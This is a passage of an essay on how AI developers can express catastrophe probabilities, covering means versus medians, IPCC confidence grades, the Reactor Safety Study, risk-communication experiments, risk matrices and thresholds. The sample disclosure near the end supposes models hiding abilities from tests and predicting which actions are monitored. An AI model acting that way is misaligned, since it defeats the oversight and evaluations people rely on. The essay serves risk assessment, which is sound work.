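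A narrow range for a rare catastrophe is suspicious. A developer that multiplied four independent factors and published a range of "1 in 12,000 to 1 in 8,000" would imply that it knew each factor to within about 10%.

### Median and mean

Readers will want one figure from the range, and the choice of figure can matter more than the range does. Suppose staff are 90% sure that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but think there is a 9% chance that it is 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 10. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1 in 900.

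Now suppose the staff learn something worrying and move two points of belief from the lowest value to the highest.

| | Belief in 1 in 100,000 | Belief in 1 in 1,000 | Belief in 1 in 10 | Median | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.11% |
| After | 88% | 9% | 3% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.31% |

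The mean nearly triples, while the median and the 90% range don't change. In both rows the mean is above the top of the range, which is possible because a small chance of a very high value can raise the mean that far.

The mean is the right figure for a decision, as it was for pooling experts' estimates. Imagine a hundred jars of balls. In ninety of them one ball in 100,000 is red, in nine it is one in 1,000, and in the last it is one in 10. Someone who draws one ball from a random jar has a 0.11% chance of getting a red one, about a hundred times the chance from a typical jar. The same calculation applies to an argument that may be flawed. If these were annual probabilities of a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the mean would imply about 1,100 expected deaths a year and the median would imply ten.

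The drawback is also the same, because 91% of the mean comes from the last jar. If the staff had put the chance of that case at 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean would have been 0.02%, and few people can tell a 0.1% suspicion from a 1% suspicion. The median is far steadier, but only because it ignores the part of the problem that matters most. A developer can avoid choosing between the mean and the median by printing both: "We think 1 in 100,000 is the most likely value, but there is a 1% chance that the true figure is about 1 in 10. Overall, we put the probability at about 1 in 900."

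A year without a catastrophe should lower the probability the staff assign to the worst case only slightly, from 1% to 0.9%.

### Raising a rating because of uncertainty

In August 2026 Anthropic's staff raised their misalignment risk rating to "low" while writing that their arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web described the change as a response to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

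In the table above, moving two points of belief raised the mean without changing the most likely value. If the boundary between "very low" and "low" were 0.2% (an invented figure), that shift would have pushed the mean over it. The decision is therefore coherent if the rating reports a mean. The August report's definition of the risk as total expected harm suggests that it does, since an expected value is a mean. The contrast between uncertainty and evidence also mostly disappears, because the cybersecurity incidents were evidence that made the bad cases more believable.

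Doubt about a very small estimate usually raises the mean, as it did for the engineer with the doubtful drawings, but not always. If staff went from being sure of 1 in 1,000 to thinking that 1 in 500 and practically zero were equally likely, the mean would stay at about 1 in 1,000.

The reasoning is still partly inconsistent, because if the mean had crossed the boundary, the arguments no longer supported "very low" under the report's definition. Perhaps staff were using "very low" for the most likely value and "low" for the mean. Or perhaps they thought the mean was still very low and added a safety margin. In that case, the published grade is higher than their estimate, and readers can't tell by how much. A safety margin does less harm when applied to the decision, for example as a stricter safeguard, than when added to the estimate.

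Staff disagreed about the change. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for anything misrepresented or left out. According to The Next Web, the model's review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. Some may have been thinking of the most likely case and others of the average. The review also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic accepted its criticisms as fair. The review itself pointed out that a model is hardly independent when checking its maker's assessment of it. Still, a count of how many senior staff favoured each grade would have given readers a better idea of the company's confidence than the word "uncertainty" did.

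### Confidence apart from likelihood

The IPCC grades confidence and likelihood separately. Under its 2010 guidance, by Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues, report authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". They then state a likelihood, such as "very unlikely", if they can defend one.

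Earlier guidance assigned numbers to confidence levels, with "high confidence" meaning about an eight-in-ten chance of being correct. This made confidence a second probability scale, and the 2010 guidance dropped the numbers. Under the new guidance, authors should give a likelihood for an event only when their confidence is high or very high. They should report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and give their reasons.

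The IPCC's 2021 report shows how to state a dangerous, poorly understood outcome separately from the likely range. For a future with very high emissions, it gives a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres cannot be ruled out, because scientists do not know enough about how ice sheets collapse.

Anthropic's February rating for new chemical and biological weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", passes part of this test because it separates the level of risk from the strength of the evidence. Later in the report, Anthropic also gives reasons for the uncertainty. It says the danger is inherently hard to connect to tests of ability, and that staff had not yet worked out which kinds of help from a model would matter most.

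The test results conflicted. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about creative biology, against 0.14 for people with doctorates, but staff considered this a weak signal because they did not know what score would be dangerous. It passed the upper threshold on three of six tasks that involved analyzing or engineering pathogens. But when experts used the model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, the plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and staff had decided beforehand that 1.8 or more would rule out the danger. Outside specialists found the model fast and wide-ranging but not reliably original. An IPCC author might call these results medium evidence with low agreement, and so low confidence.

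The phrase does worse on precision. "Substantial uncertainty" is not on any published scale, so readers cannot tell whether it means more or less than the "some uncertainty" in the September system card. It also does not show which way the estimate is likely to be wrong, although the staff were mostly unsure whether the danger was greater than it looked. A better version would be: "We put the probability at p. We have low confidence in this figure because our tests disagree and we do not know which kinds of help matter most. It is more likely to be too low than too high."

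Developers should not copy the IPCC's whole system. Its rule against giving a likelihood without high confidence would leave almost every AI catastrophe without a probability, which is roughly the position Anthropic reached in October 2025. A board deciding on a release will act on some probability even if nobody writes it down. The IPCC's vocabulary can also mislead, since someone who reads "low confidence that the risk is low" may well conclude that the risk is high. A confidence grade works best when it explains why a range is wide.

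### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear regulators learned in the 1970s that a published range can be too narrow. In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen's team used fault trees to estimate the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of 1 in 3,000. Critics called the study's list of accidents incomplete. A short executive summary presented the results to the public.

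After complaints from critics and members of Congress, the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the error bounds were "greatly understated". Data on many failures were thin, and the team had struggled to put numbers on failures with a shared cause and how operators behave in an emergency. The reviewers also criticised some of the statistics and called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". They thought people had misused the summary in arguments about reactor safety. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable.

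The criticism of the error bounds matters for the central figure too. If the logarithm of an uncertain probability follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2).

If the top of the 90% range is k times the median, σ is ln k ÷ 1.645. The table shows how quickly the mean rises above the median as the range widens.

| Top of the 90% range, as a multiple of the median | Mean, as a multiple of the median |
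|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 50 |

The study's upper bound was nearly seven times its central figure. If that figure was a median, the mean was about 1 in 10,000. If the top of the range should have been thirty times the median, the mean was about 1 in 2,400. The Lewis group could therefore decline to call the estimate too low and still give regulators a reason to treat the risk as several times higher.

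The reviewers praised the study as an honest effort and wanted regulators to use its techniques more. They complained that the Commission had paid too little attention to its finding that small leaks, minor disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed much of the risk. The study's ranking of dangers held up better than its estimate of the total risk. In March 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after a minor disturbance, followed by a stuck valve and operators' misreading of the situation.

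### What readers make of a range

Developers may fear that a wide range will make them look incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested a similar concern in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts such as an unemployment figure. Some saw a numerical range beside it, and others saw a sentence warning that the true figure might be higher or lower. People who saw the range recognised that the figure was uncertain, but their trust in it and in its source fell only slightly. The verbal warning reduced trust more. This suggests that developers would lose more trust by writing "with substantial uncertainty" than by giving a range.

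Those ranges were narrow, though, and nobody in the experiments had to interpret a figure that might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic (1995) tested ranges for small environmental health risks, which are closer to the present case. Some readers took a range as a sign of honesty, and others as a sign that the agency was incompetent. A developer should probably expect both reactions.

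A range can also mislead people who trust it. Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory (2015) asked people which values inside a numerical range they thought most likely. Some favoured the middle and others thought every value equally likely. The pattern was similar for ranges of probabilities and of outcomes. People who were better with numbers more often favoured the middle, as did people who also saw a best estimate. Showing people a simple picture of the distribution reduced the disagreement.

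These interpretations give very different results when the range is hundredfold. A reader who treats every value between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 as equally likely will settle on an average of about 1 in 2,000, while one who thinks in powers of ten will settle on 1 in 10,000. The staff in the worked example had exactly this range, but their mean was about 1 in 900, which neither reader would guess.

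Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) found that people interpret a range to suit what they already believe. Given a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a reader who thinks AI fears are overblown can quote the low end, and a worried reader can quote the high end. Telling participants how the values were distributed reduced this tendency. Printing the mean beside the range, with a sentence on how likely the worst case is, should help for the same reason.

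### The case against a single probability

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a probability is the wrong kind of answer to questions about AI catastrophes. Probability suits randomness, such as which face of a die will land upwards, but the main problem in AI is ignorance, which is more like not knowing what is printed on the faces. Lohn recommends two other quantities from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

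Suppose a developer runs its models on 20 equally busy internal platforms. Staff have checked the monitoring on 12 and found a gap on one. A model then does something harmful on one of the 20, chosen at random. Will anyone notice?

- The Belief that nobody will is 1/20, or 5%, because staff know of one platform with a gap.
- The Plausibility is 9/20, or 45%, because they know that 11 platforms have no gap and the other nine might.
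- A probability based on the platforms they have checked would be 1/12, or about 8%.

Lohn writes such a position as a triplet of certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, here [0.05, 0.55, 0.40]. If staff checked the remaining eight platforms and found one more gap, ignorance would fall to zero, and the lower bound, best estimate and upper bound would all be 10%.

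The triplets distinguish people who give the same probability but have different amounts of evidence. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, 250 times the sceptics' figure. Lohn points out that 25% could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], the view of someone who knows a lot and thinks extinction fairly unlikely, or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the view of someone who has hardly any evidence, a quarter of which points to extinction. The first person should be hard to persuade otherwise, and the second should want more research immediately. Lohn suggests that some of the disagreement among experts comes from treating such different judgements as the same. Asking people not only for a probability but also how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome would distinguish these judgements.

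Developers should ask those questions, which takes almost no effort, but replacing probability is harder to defend. A board given the second triplet knows that a catastrophe has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. It will release nearly anything if it acts on Belief and nothing if it acts on Plausibility. It needs some way to weigh the range between the two figures, and a probability is one. Belief in an unprecedented catastrophe will also tend to stay close to zero until something terrible has happened, because there is so little direct evidence to raise it.

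Belief from different experts can also be hard to combine. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, imagined two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule, the standard rule in evidence theory, discards combinations that contradict each other. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, so the rule makes it certain, although both thought it very unlikely. The usual solution is to discount the experts' judgements for unreliability before combining them, as Lohn does for experts with partial knowledge. If each doctor is treated as 90% reliable, the rule gives the tumour a Belief of about 1%, which is sensible, but the 90% is itself a subjective probability.

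Differences in terminology probably explain less of the disagreement than Lohn hopes. The groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shared definitions and debated for months, but still disagreed widely. A range with a mean also distinguishes the two people who said 25%, if their ranges are honest. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, so readers who treat them as a range may misinterpret them.

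### Scenarios with a price

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can give a probability to an event nobody has thought of, and that people tend to imagine only disasters like those that have already happened. They propose that one team write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, that insurance underwriters working independently of the writers estimate how likely and how costly each would be, and that decision-makers combine the results. Repeating the exercise should help people imagine more possible catastrophes before they occur.

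Terrorism insurance provides the precedent. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the amount of explosive and the wind. No such attack had happened, but the insurers could work out which buildings and workers they covered downwind.

For AI, suppose underwriters estimate the probability of an attack on hospitals at 1 in 2,000 a year and the loss at $80 billion. They estimate the probability of an engineered pandemic at 1 in 50,000 a year and the loss at $5 trillion. The expected losses are $40 million and $100 million a year. A board could see that the rarer event matters more, and a critic could dispute either figure separately.

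The precedent is only partial, however, because the Atlanta question asked insurers for the size of the loss, not the chance of the attack. For a model with hidden aims, underwriters would be guessing like everyone else. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process cannot remove this deeper ambiguity.

Detailed stories also distort judgement. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. Another group judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's probability was about three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. Carpenter and colleagues expect that spelling out a vague fear will instead calm people by showing how much has to go wrong, and either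 effect is possible. Keeping the underwriters apart from the writers helps, and so would having the underwriters price a bare outline before they read the full story.

The total also depends on how many scenarios the writers think of. Listing too few would understate the risk, while listing many could overstate it if overlapping events are counted twice. The list still needs Kaplan and Garrick's entry for "other", and the developer can get some evidence for its size by freezing the list and checking each new incident against it. If three of the next ten incidents match nothing on the list, the entry for "other" should be large.

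## Giving small probabilities a scale of comparison

A board can weigh an expected loss of $100 million a year against its other costs. But someone who reads only that a catastrophe has a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening next year has nothing to compare that number with, and may react in much the same way to 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 500,000.

### Why very different risks look alike

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant to test whether they could distinguish a safer plant from a more dangerous one. Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that the average insurance premium these people would pay was the same for chances of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. It was also much the same for 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

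Each person in those experiments saw only one probability, as most readers of a risk report do. Nearly anyone who saw 1 in 100,000 beside 1 in a million would know which was worse, though not necessarily how much worse. In another study that Sunstein cites, people saw two reductions in the risk of serious injury, 4 in 100,000 and 12 in 100,000. They were willing to pay only 20% more for the second, though it was three times as large.

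Kunreuther and colleagues also compared the plant with more familiar dangers, such as car accidents, and concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. A single remark such as "less likely than a plane crash" probably isn't enough. A reader needs comparisons with several other events, some more likely and some less likely.

Without comparisons, many people sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". Sunstein describes insurance experiments in which people paid little or nothing when the probability was below some threshold, and far more than the expected loss when it was above. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found a similar split. They also found that what people would pay depended much more on how worried they were than on the probability they had in mind. When the exact probability was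 unclear, making it a thousand times higher had almost no effect on what they would pay.

Strong feelings weaken the influence of probability further. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the two figures were $7 and $10. The deaths of millions of people are more like the shock than like losing $20, so a vivid account of an AI catastrophe could lead readers to nearly ignore the probability given with it.

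### Single trips and fifty years of driving

The period over which a writer states a risk can change whether a reader considers it large enough to matter. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried to explain why so few American drivers wore seat belts. They estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, so drivers had long experience of going unbelted without harm. Over fifty years and 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%.

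The researchers gave the single-trip figures to 41 people and the fifty-year figures to 38. Four people in the first group (10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a belt, while 39% of the second group expected to wear one more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second. But each group also read an argument, the first that belts were "just not necessary" and the second that they were "quite important", so the arguments may explain as much of the difference as the numbers do.

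Later experiments varied only the period over which the risk was stated. People decided whether to insure an imaginary house, and a few, picked at random, received real money according to their choices. Those who read that the house had a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years were about 15 percentage points more likely to buy insurance than those who read the equivalent, a 1% chance each year. The difference lasted through 15 rounds, even though most people saw many years pass without a flood.

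Stating a risk over a longer period works less well for smaller risks. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, notes that a yearly risk of 0.1% is only 1% over ten years, which may still be too small to affect anyone. It suggests that insurers might instead mention an 18% chance over 200 years. An AI developer can't sensibly do that, because it replaces its models within months. It can give one-year and ten-year figures and explain what the ten-year figure assumes about future models.

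### Denominators and the "1 in X" format

*How to make a risk seem riskier* describes a 1997 experiment in which Kimihiko Yamagishi asked people to rate the danger of well-known causes of death. Participants rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100. The second rate is nearly twice the first, but participants paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group.

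The "1 in X" format can make a risk seem larger. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports an experiment that presented the same risks in four formats. Compared with a percentage, "x in 100" raised the perceived risk by 11 points, "x in 1,000" by 13 and "1 in x" by 30. The smallest risk in the experiment was 0.1%, and the gap may narrow for smaller ones. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* also found a "1 in X" bias, so the effect is not limited to medicine. One explanation is that readers picture the one person affected.

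No format is neutral. A developer that wrote "0.1%" for one danger and "1 in 1,000" for another would make the second sound worse, though the probabilities are equal. "1 in X" also makes risks awkward to compare, because a larger X means a smaller risk. Using a common denominator avoids both problems. A developer can write 5 in 100,000 for sabotage and 20 in 100,000 for a biological attack, instead of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000. A range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 becomes "1 to 10 in 10,000".

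The denominator also has to refer to something. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical advice, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". The first version states the period and the group. For an AI catastrophe there is no group of cases to count, so "1 in 10,000" could suggest that 10,000 similar companies or years exist. Adding "per year" and saying that the figure is a judgement helps prevent this misreading.

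Even a clear number can be hard to interpret without a comparison. *What Is My Cancer Risk?* gives the example of a 7% lifetime risk of breast cancer, which most people cannot call high or low without knowing the usual risk. The comparison should be with a similar kind of risk. A chemical company seldom reassures its neighbours by telling them that its plant is less dangerous than smoking, even if the figures are right, because the neighbours, unlike smokers, did not choose the risk. For an AI catastrophe, the closest comparisons are dangers that people do not choose and that could kill very many at once.

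### Limits in nuclear power, industry and aviation

A reader also wants to know whether a risk is low enough, which depends on who bears it. Sunstein notes that one person can reasonably ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, but a regulator responsible for 200 million people who all face it should expect 400 deaths. In the standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before analysing the risks. Anthropic has not published a numerical threshold for "low" risk, but regulators in several older industries have set numerical thresholds for acceptable risk.

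The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its limits on risks that people already faced. Under its 1986 safety goals, an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million a year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. For everyday decisions, the Commission's staff use a simpler target of no more than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 reactor-years.

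In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The limit for workers was about the highest risk that people in the most dangerous trades faced in practice. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because the risk is imposed on them.

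Aircraft designers work to a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each possible catastrophic failure. This limit also came from a comparison with past accidents. Earlier airliners had about one fatal accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators therefore allowed a new design one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

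Murray and colleagues, who favour numerical limits for AI, convert aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour into one catastrophe every 114,155 aircraft-years. But that limit applies to each type of failure, so the figure for all 100 types together is one catastrophe every 1,140 aircraft-years, approximately. Comparing a model's total risk with the first figure would hold the model to a standard 100 times stricter than the one for the whole aircraft.

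### Frequency-number curves

Limits on the risk to one person are a poor guide to the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, so safety engineers use a frequency-number curve for these. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes go up in powers of ten. The curve is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart, and a site is too dangerous if its curve rises above the line at any point.

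HSE offers one point for such a line. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often extend the line by lowering the frequency limit tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, so that F × N = 0.01 at every point.

The Dutch authorities used a steeper line for hazardous sites. It allowed accidents that kill ten or more people once in 100,000 years and those that kill 100 or more once in 10 million years, so accidents with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times rarer. Critics object that steep lines give more weight to a death in a large accident than to one in a small accident, so a government that follows them will save fewer people for the same money. Supporters reply that large disasters do harm that a death toll leaves out, such as the collapse of local services. This argument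 is stronger for a global catastrophe, because there might be nobody left to send help.

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. A person picked at random would have a 1 in 800 chance of dying in it, so the yearly risk to each person is 1 in 8 million.

| Test | Limit | Developer's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
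| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths, per person | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 8 million | Passes |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level, per person | 1 in a million | 1 in 8 million | Passes |
| HSE's limit for accidents killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Passes |
| HSE's limit extended to 10 million deaths | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | Fails by a factor of 100,000 |

The developer could truthfully announce that it met three official standards. It meets the standards for individual risk because the danger is spread over everyone alive, and it meets HSE's published limit because that limit is the same for 10 million deaths as for 50. The last row is also open to question, because HSE chose its figure for industrial sites and no regulator has endorsed extending the line by a factor of 200,000, to 10 million deaths. Still, the factor of 100,000 is so large that a moderately different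 line would not change the result.

### Expected harm and risk matrices

The developer's risk is 0.0001 × 10 million, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the event killed 50 people instead, the same probability would mean 0.005 expected deaths a year, or on average one death every 200 years. Both events have a "very low" probability and are roughly large enough to count as catastrophes under some definition, but their expected harm differs by a factor of 200,000.

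Expected harm alone can make a frequent small accident look the same as a rare disaster, as Kaplan and Garrick warned, so a writer should give the probability and the number of deaths as well as their product.

Companies often combine probability and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a rating such as "medium". The EU Code accepts matrices for reporting risk. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that matrices often hide the differences that matter most. A matrix with one cell for "very low probability, catastrophic" could give the same rating to a risk with 1,000 expected deaths and a risk with 0.005. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

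A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. For example, a simple matrix might split probability at 50% and losses at $50 million. It rates a hazard "high" if both are in the upper half, "low" if both are in the lower half, and "medium" otherwise.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $10 million | $6.5 million | Medium |
| B | 40% | $35 million | $14 million | Low |
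| C | 5% | $70 million | $3.5 million | Medium |

A risk matrix can give its lowest rating to the hazard with the largest expected loss, so that a manager who dealt with the higher-rated hazards first would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox showed that this can happen when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones, and called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Disasters usually follow that pattern, since small accidents are common and huge ones are rare.

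Matrices are useful because they are quick to make and a group that fills one in has to discuss every hazard on its list. A matrix is less harmful if its bands have numerical limits. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that the probabilities of novel AI risks cannot be estimated precisely, and recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. Murray and colleagues note that the method uses a matrix with ten levels.

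Suppose one cell of the matrix covers probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and deaths from 1 million to 10 million. Expected deaths in that cell range from 100 to 10,000. In the cell for the next higher probability band, they range from 1,000 to 100,000. A hazard with 9,000 expected deaths could therefore rate below one with 1,500, but the lower-rated hazard can have at most ten times the expected deaths of the higher-rated one. If the bands were described in words without numbers, the error would have no such limit. The developer already needs both estimates to use the matrix, so it might as well print them and their product.

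### Numerical thresholds for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability of harm. For example, a risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people want to prevent, but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk thresholds could play a more direct part if risk estimates improve.

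The criminal groups in Murray and colleagues' method can illustrate the middle step. In the invented example, criminals make 1,000 ransom attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. If society will tolerate at most $25 million a year in added losses, a model may raise the success rate to at most 2.5%. The developer then asks experts which score on a test of hacking ability would produce that rate, and adopts the score as its capability threshold. A critic can then dispute either the $25 million limit or the experts' judgment about which score corresponds to it.

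Murray and colleagues also favor numbers because they make predictions easier to refute. If a developer predicts that its model will multiply yearly cyber losses by ten and losses hardly change, the prediction was clearly wrong. A prediction that losses will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

A company whose estimate is slightly above a limit of 1 in 10,000 has an incentive to revise it downward, as it would near the boundary between two labels, and a wide range makes that easier. If its staff's median estimate were 1 in 100,000 and their mean 1 in 900, the company would meet the limit using the median but not the mean. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dealt with this by specifying that its safety goals apply to mean estimates. An AI threshold would need the same rule, set by someone other than the developer.

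Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute worry about who sets the limits. In a 2025 paper on AI and national security, they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones and weakened the standards that protect people from military and other critical systems. They think society should decide democratically how much risk to accept, and that AI should meet the existing limits for those systems. This works well for AI that controls a reactor or a weapon, but less well for a general model whose worst outcome is a pandemic, because the existing limits give the contradictory results in the table above.

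Other critics fear that comparisons make weak estimates seem more reliable than they are. For example, *Risk Comparisons for Involuntary Risks*, a University of Delaware lecture slide, reproduces a 1980 table that gives a person's yearly risk of death as 1 in 5,000 from influenza, 1 in 455,000 from floods and 1 in 10 million from nuclear power plants. Public health officials can count deaths from influenza and floods, but the slide doesn't tell readers that the nuclear figure has to come largely from calculation. The Reactor Safety Study's public summary, from which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later withdrew its endorsement, also compared reactor accidents with meteorite strikes.

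The imaginary developer's 1 in 8 million would fall between floods and nuclear power in that table, and a press officer could correctly calculate that this is about eighteen times lower than the risk of dying in a flood. However, the flood figure comes from years of records and the AI figure from a panel's opinions. Wisakanto and colleagues add a reason to doubt comparisons with engineering in particular, which is that analysts can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates but cannot do the same for a modern AI system, which may also fail in new ways.

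These are good reasons to be careful with comparisons, but leaving them out does not stop readers from making their own. Someone who reads "low" compares it with whatever risk comes to mind, and nobody can check that comparison. The older industries' limits also rest on calculation as well as counting, because regulators cannot watch an aircraft type for a billion hours before approving it, or wait 10,000 years to see whether a reactor core melts. They use calculated figures because they would otherwise have to decide without any, and they ask to see the calculation.

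A developer can reduce the danger by showing where each figure comes from. The table below does this for the imaginary developer. Its figures all use the same denominator and cover the same period, and its events could all kill very many people who had not chosen the risk.

| Event | Chances in a million, per year | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills 10 million people within two years | About 20,000 | Two cases, in 1918 and 2020, in a little over a century |
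| Catastrophe caused by the developer's models that kills 10 million people | 100 | Judgement of an expert panel |
| Impact of an asteroid at least a kilometre wide | About 2 | Counts of craters and telescope surveys |

The AI risk is about a two-hundredth of the pandemic risk and fifty times the asteroid risk. The last column shows that the AI figure has the weakest support of the three, though the pandemic figure rests on only two pandemics. The asteroid figure is a long-run average, which overstates the danger for the coming century because astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids and none is on course to hit the Earth. If the panel's 90% range for the AI figure ran from 1 to 1,000 in a million, the developer should print that range in the table, where it would include the asteroid figure and still lie well below the pandemic figure.

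## Assembling the statement and testing it on readers

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic assessed "the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". The version below adds a probability and the other parts to the repaired form of that sentence. The developer, the panel and their figures are invented, and only the two comparisons with natural disasters are real.

> We estimate a probability of about 40 in 100,000 that, between 1 September 2026 and 31 August 2027, a model we have released or use internally will act against our intentions and thereby cause an event that kills at least a million people within five years of the action. This is a judgement, not a measurement. We count only events that would not have happened without our models, and we assume that our monitoring and filters work as well as they did on 1 September, including the gaps we know about. If every major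 developer had models and practices like ours, we would put the total at about 400 in 100,000. We think there is a 90% chance that the true figure for our models is between 1 and 300 in 100,000. Our confidence is low, because the estimate depends mainly on whether our models can hide abilities from our tests. We think there is a 3% chance that they can, in which case the probability is about 1,000 in 100,000. Otherwise it is about 10 in 100,000. Estimates from six of our employees averaged 7 in 100,000, and estimates from six outsiders averaged 73 in 100,000. The highest, 250 in 100,000, came from an outsider who thinks a model could predict which of its actions we monitor. For comparison, four respiratory pandemics since 1900 have each killed at least a million people, a rate of about 3,000 in 100,000 per year, and asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth at a rate of about 0.2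 in 100,000 per year. If our tests this winter show that a model has hidden an ability, we will raise our estimate to about 500 in 100,000. If they don't, we will lower it to about 20 in 100,000.

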